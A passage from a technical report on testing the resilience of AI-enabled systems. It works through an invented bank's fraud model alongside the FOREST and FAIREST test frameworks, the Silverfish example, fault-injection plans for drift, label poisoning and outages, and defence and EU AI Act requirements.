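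The last resort is to prepare the files by hand. If a review then takes eight minutes instead of five, the bank's 25 reviewers can handle 1,250 cases a day instead of 2,000. That is enough for ordinary days, even if the model is unavailable for weeks. During a fraud attack, when 2,000 cases arrive each day, they would fall behind by 750 a day.

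## Testing resilience and judging the evidence

The bank now has a fallback, conditions for releasing a repaired model, 25 reviewers and a second supplier. Together, these should keep it above its floor when thieves change their method, but nobody has tested them in combination. Ordinary model tests wouldn't show whether they work, because those tests measure a model's performance when nothing has gone wrong.

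*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue for people who audit AI, assigns "performs correctly" and "fails safely" to separate audits with different methods. It labels the audit of safe failure "emerging" because its compilers have not yet turned it into a working procedure. Researchers working for the US defence department have made more progress on a method for weapons and have begun adapting it to AI.

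### FOREST divides a response into parts

The Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test (FOREST) came from a project to find resilience measures that testers can use while a system is in development. SERC's *Developmental Test and Evaluation (DTE&A) and Cyberattack Resilient Systems* (2021) focuses on cyberattacks against weapons, but says the main findings apply to operational resilience in general.

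Beling, McDermott and colleagues (2021), in *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyber Resilient Systems*, contrast resilience with assurance, which is justified confidence that a system works as intended and has no exploitable vulnerabilities. They call assurance a static property of the system as built and resilience a dynamic property of how it behaves. A resilience test therefore starts from the assumption that an attack has succeeded. (A bank that retrains its model weekly builds part of its system anew each time, so even its assurance is not static.)

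FOREST breaks the response to an attack into elements that testers can examine separately. The bank's version might look like this:

| Element | What testers examine | A question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Speed and accuracy of detection | Does an alarm follow a fall in the catch rate within a day? |
| Isolation | Accuracy in finding the affected parts, and whether further diagnosis is worth the delay | Can staff tell new fraud from a broken data feed? |
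| Options | Number of responses available for each loss scenario | What can staff do if the rules fail too? |
| Evaluation | Whether each response is available, and how usable operators find it | Can an analyst see how many honest payments the rules would block? |
| Confidence | Self-tests, training, and consistency between operators | Do two analysts with the same evidence make the same choice? |
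| Readiness | Whether the mission can continue in the fallback mode | Can the bank run on its fallback for six days? |
| Execution | Whether the switch works and the system stays stable | Does the system keep switching back and forth? |

In *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyberattack Resilient Systems*, Beling and Standard (2022) count eight elements but list testing considerations for only these seven. The eighth is presumably retesting after an event and throughout the system's life, which appears in SERC's account of their work.

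Testers can quantify the elements. For sensing, Beling and colleagues divide the number of loss scenarios the system sensed by the number testers emulated. Suppose the bank's testers simulate new fraud on 20 of 100 replayed days and the monitors detect it on 18 of them, giving a ratio of 0.9. Testers should also report the share of alarms that were false, because the ratio doesn't include false alarms. If the monitors also raised an alarm on eight of the 80 days without simulated fraud, almost a third of all their alarms were false.

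Many ordinary tests change only a system's surroundings, but Beling and colleagues point out that a resilience test also has to change the system's internal states. The bank can test its response to drift by sending disguised fraud through the payment feed. To test its response to poisoning, it has to put false labels into a copy of the training pipeline, which a bank that rents its model would not have.

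Good test results for every element do not show that the system is resilient. Beling and Standard (2022), in *Measurable Requirements for Operational Resilience*, warn that requirements written for the elements measure components, and help evaluate resilience only when testers combine them with other data. If a response needs seven elements that each work 95% of the time and fail independently, it succeeds only about 70% of the time. Failures may also be linked. For example, an analyst who doubts the diagnosis will probably hesitate over the switch.

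### Silverfish has three minutes

The worked example for FOREST is Silverfish, a fictional weapon system. Horowitz, Beling and colleagues invented it in *Cyber Security Requirements Methodology* (2018) to try out an earlier method. McDermott, Clifford and colleagues reused it in *Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test (FOREST) Part II* (2022) to derive resilience requirements.

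One operator, in a vehicle about 150 metres away, controls 50 ground-based weapons spread over 100 acres of open field near a sensitive site. Seismic, acoustic and infrared sensors locate intruders and classify them as people or vehicles, and a drone watches the approaches. The designers worry that the weapons may go off when somebody wanders in by chance, or may not go off when an adversary is crossing.

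A resilience test should record how long recovery takes, as well as whether it happens. The drone can give roughly five minutes' warning before an adversary's vehicle starts to cross the field, and the crossing would take about three more minutes at the vehicle's assumed top speed of 10 miles an hour. Suppose a hacker has tampered with the operator's commands, one of the attacks Horowitz and colleagues worked through. Within those eight minutes or so, a person or the system itself has to notice the tampering, work out which parts of the system are still trustworthy and switch to a safe configuration. A fallback that takes ten minutes to start would be too late to help, but it would still pass a test that recorded only whether it started.

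Silverfish has a sentinel that watches for attacks. Depending on the function, the sentinel can reconfigure the system and inform the operator, recommend a response, or leave the decision to people. Horowitz and colleagues built a prototype from Raspberry Pi hobby computers. Its timer measured how long the weapon controls stayed out of action, from when an attack was detected until the operator switched to a resilient configuration. The researchers could also turn the sentinel off and demonstrate the same attack without it.

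The researchers called their results promising, but the results are poor evidence that the method works, because the same people invented the fictional weapon, the attacks and the defences. A fictional weapon is still useful for teaching, since its inventors can publish details that the owner of a real one would keep secret.

The team then tried FOREST on a real defence programme. *Measuring Operational Resilience Pilot* (Standard and Beling, 2023) describes how to measure the result. A test system injects a loss scenario. The sentinel counts the hazardous actions that follow and times how long the system stays in a hazardous state, with and without its resilient mode. Testers repeat this in many simulated runs, drawing the recovery times from a distribution. The slides contain no measurements.

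The most valuable part of a test is running the same scenario with and without the protection, because this isolates what the protection contributed. The distribution of recovery times matters too. Suppose the bank takes one day to notice new fraud in nine cases out of ten, and ten days in the other. Its fallback catches 63.5% of fraud during the six days of repair. The bank then stays just inside its limit of 4,000 extra missed frauds in the nine fast cases, but misses more than 11,000 in the slow one. A team that ran only three tests would have a 73% chance of never seeing the slow case.

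### FAIREST extends the framework to AI

SERC published FAIREST, which extends FOREST to AI-enabled systems, in December 2025. It has three phases: resilience planning, resilient response and human-AI teaming. SERC counts nine testable elements across the phases, linked in a network rather than in a fixed order. In its public summary, SERC names only eight: degradation detection, root cause attribution, response, evaluation, operator confidence, operator readiness, execution assurance and retesting.

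Most of these have a counterpart in FOREST, but two changes matter for a component that learns. FAIREST's testers look for degradation rather than an attack, which includes drift that no attacker caused. They also look for the root cause, whereas FOREST's testers identify which parts of the system are affected. At the bank, an analyst might locate the problem in the fraud model within minutes and still not know whether retraining would help.

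In SERC's demonstration, several simulated agents crossed a minefield as visibility fell. Agents using the FAIREST-based strategy encountered fewer mines than those using the degraded model, but SERC's summary doesn't include the size of the difference, which could be small or large.

One simulation like this can show that a team can apply the framework, and that the team's strategy beat a degraded model under one disturbance. It can't show much about FAIREST itself, which is a way of planning tests. To evaluate FAIREST, researchers would have to give it to some teams and an ordinary test plan to others, then subject all their systems to disturbances that none of the teams had seen. A simple remedy, such as slowing down in poor visibility, would also have been a tougher comparison for the strategy than the degraded model. Measuring operator confidence and readiness would require tests with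 real operators.

Reduced visibility is also an accidental disturbance. SERC plans to model attacks with the help of cyber testers and to determine threshold values. Until then, a tester can use FAIREST to choose what to measure, but needs another source to decide how good the result must be.

### Injecting faults into the fraud system

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault under controlled conditions and recording what follows. When the bank's testers disguise fraudulent payments, they already know which payments are fraudulent, so they can measure the catch rate at once instead of waiting 30 days for labels.

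Experiments have concentrated on parts of a response. For example, Zeng and colleagues tested diagnosis on a printing line, the chess experiment tested how people use bad advice, and *Compound AI System Reliability* examines how faults spread. The bank has to test the whole response, because a correct diagnosis doesn't help if the analyst on duty doesn't act on it.

Its testers can replay payments that are more than 30 days old through a copy of the system, so that no customer suffers. They could plan three disturbances:

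| | Drift | Corrupted labels | Loss of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers do | Disguise 800 frauds a day that the model would normally catch | File false fraud reports, then let the pipeline retrain | Stop the model from answering |
| Detection | Within a day, through audits and complaints | Before the poisoned version enters service | Within minutes |
| Diagnosis | Older versions miss the same frauds | A version from before the reports wrongly blocks fewer payments | The server logs show the failure |
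| Fallback | The model plus the most accurate rules | An earlier version, or the full rules | The full rules |
| Recovery | At least 85.5% of fraud caught within 7 days | A model retrained without the false reports passes the release tests | The saved model runs again with its matching settings |
| Operator action | The duty analyst adds the rules within 15 minutes of confirming the problem | Somebody stops the release | The duty analyst switches to the rules within 15 minutes |

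To simulate drift, testers could give fraudulent payments the amounts and times of day typical of honest ones. They should prepare several kinds of disguise, including some that also get past the written rules. If every disguised fraud still breaks a rule, the rule-based fallback is bound to do well.

To test the effect of corrupted labels, suppose testers use 50 accounts to file 20 false reports each. These 1,000 reports would make up about 7% of the week's fraud labels if all 14,000 real frauds were also labelled. If each account could file only three reports before a member of staff reviewed them, only 150 would get through, or about 1% of the labels. The test would show whether 1% is enough to do damage, which depends on how closely the false reports resemble one another. Testers should record both when the false reports began and when the poisoned version entered service, because a bank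 that catches the problem between those times loses only some training data.

The bank can predict part of the last test's result without running it. With only its full set of rules, the bank would wrongly block about 1,000 more payments a day than its 25 reviewers can handle, so after six days about 6,000 customers would be waiting. The bank needs the test to find problems nobody has thought of. For example, the rules might read a field that the model's own software fills in, so the fallback would fail together with the model.

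For comparison, the bank should also repeat each disturbance with the fallback disabled, and replay quiet days to count false alarms. Some runs should combine disturbances, such as new fraud during an outage at the supplier whose model prepares the case files. The exercises with staff should be unannounced and take place on shifts with new analysts as well as experienced ones.

Automated parts are easy to test many times, which matters because a few successes prove little. If the switch to the rules works in all 20 of 20 trials, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. After 300 trials without a failure, the highest plausible rate drops to about 1%. The fraud team could not do 300 exercises, so the evidence about people will always be weaker.

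### What defence and EU rules ask for

US defence programmes already have to show some resilience, because the Joint Staff's ten cyber survivability attributes are part of a mandatory performance requirement for joint systems. In Beling and Standard's 2022 list, the first six attributes concern prevention, such as controlling access and hardening the attack surface. Beling and Standard place the start of resilience at the seventh, which is to monitor the system and detect anomalies. The last three are to manage performance during a cyber event, to recover, and to keep the configuration suited to the current threat. Programmes in the highest of five risk categories should normally meet nine or ten attributes, and those in the lowest, one to three.

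The sample requirements are specific enough to test, but they fit a learned component unevenly:

- Under the seventh attribute, the system must report anomalies such as configuration changes, slowed processing or lost functions within a time that the sponsor sets. Silent degradation of a model involves none of these, so the designers would have to add a measure of whether its answers are right.
- The ninth attribute asks for restoration from a trusted source within a set number of hours. Like any reload, this helps against tampering but not against drift.
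- The tenth includes a machine-readable list of the system's hardware and software, with all their dependencies. For a learned component, the list would also need the training data and labels.

The attributes also concern cyber events, so a programme could satisfy them without testing for ordinary drift. Other defence guidance covers more. *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a responsible AI checklist, includes a check that testers have covered drift, poisoning, adversarial attack and human error. The National Academies' committee wants cyber testers to attack the availability, integrity and confidentiality of the AI component itself, as well as the software around it.

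Beling and Standard complain that government cyber tests have come after the design was complete, often without money or time to fix the problems found. According to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, all defence systems and services now require cyber testing during development, including technologies not yet in a formal acquisition programme.

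In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article lists backups as one way to do this. It also calls for measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model. If a system keeps learning while in use, its provider must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

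These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

A tester can cite Article 15 to justify every disturbance in the bank's plan, but the article sets no performance floor, recovery time or number of trials. A provider could appear to comply with a fallback that nobody has rehearsed, unless the assessor asks to see it work. The article may not apply to the invented bank, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. DORA would still require the bank to test its resilience, as *The AI Resilience Gap* explains.

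### Why a passed test can mislead

Testers can inject only the disturbances they think of. According to *CERERE* (2025), penetration tests and red-team exercises mostly reuse known vulnerabilities and procedures, so they don't validate a system's resilience to new attacks. They also often leave the system's countermeasures out of the evaluation. The paper proposes an automated environment for measuring resilience, which makes it easier to try many variations, but somebody still has to decide what the software may vary. The bank partly addresses this problem, at little expense, by letting outsiders devise a surprise twice a year.

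Conditions in a simulator can also be easier than those in the real world. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between performance under optimised test conditions and results with real people. In the bank's replay, testers must invent the customers' complaints. If they assume that one victim in ten complains within a day and the true share is one in fifty, the detection test gives too good a result. The disguised fraud also begins abruptly, which makes it easier to notice than a method that spreads among thieves over several weeks.

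Real thieves would soon notice which payments the bank had started to block, and a test on recorded fraud leaves out that reaction. In the test, the model and the most accurate rules together catch 1,270 of 2,000 frauds a day, 270 of them through the rules. If thieves learn to avoid half of the rules' blocks, the catch rate falls from about 64% to about 57%, which is below the floor. The bank should therefore run a test in which someone plays the thieves and can change tactics after each day's results.

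Repeated attempts also weaken a test. Suppose a bad model has a 5% chance of passing the release test by luck. If the team submits ten slightly different bad versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The bank should record every attempt and keep some confirmed frauds for a final test that the team can't repeat.

A failed test is more informative than a pass, which may only mean that the test missed the system's weak point. Beling and Standard report that operational cyber tests of defence systems routinely find that the systems are not survivable, even though the tests are brief, incomplete and restricted in what they may damage. A system that fails under these limits is unlikely to do better against a determined enemy.

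### When results expire

Beling and Standard also warn that survivability and resilience degrade over time while threats improve, and want testing to continue after a system enters service. Retraining a learned component also changes the system. The bank retrains its model 52 times a year, and each version could respond differently to the same disturbance.

That doesn't make every old result worthless. What ends the validity of a result depends on what it measured:

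- How far the catch rate falls under a given disguise is a fact about one version of the model. It expires at the next retraining.
- A successful switch to the rules remains good evidence until somebody changes the software, the rules or the data they use.
- The rules' own catch rate expires when thieves change their methods, even if nobody at the bank has changed anything.
- The fraud team's response time holds only while the team, its tools and its workload stay much the same.
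- A result for a rented model can expire on any day, without notice.

The bank can therefore rerun the automated drift and poisoning tests on every new version and run the full exercises only twice a year, with an extra one after a big change in staff or software. It could record next to each result the condition under which it stops being valid, so that whoever approves a release can see which evidence is out of date.

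The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For a system that keeps learning after it goes on the market, changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the original assessment do not count as substantial. As with the FDA's change plans, the approach depends on how well the provider anticipated the changes.

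Real disturbances are the best check on the tests. When thieves next change their method, the bank should record the same things as in its exercises: when it noticed, what it thought the cause was, how long the switch took, and how many frauds and honest payments it got wrong. If the bank expected from its exercises to detect the change within a day but took four days, the simulated complaints or thieves probably made detection too easy. The bank should then correct the simulator and rerun the tests that relied on it, including the ones it passed.
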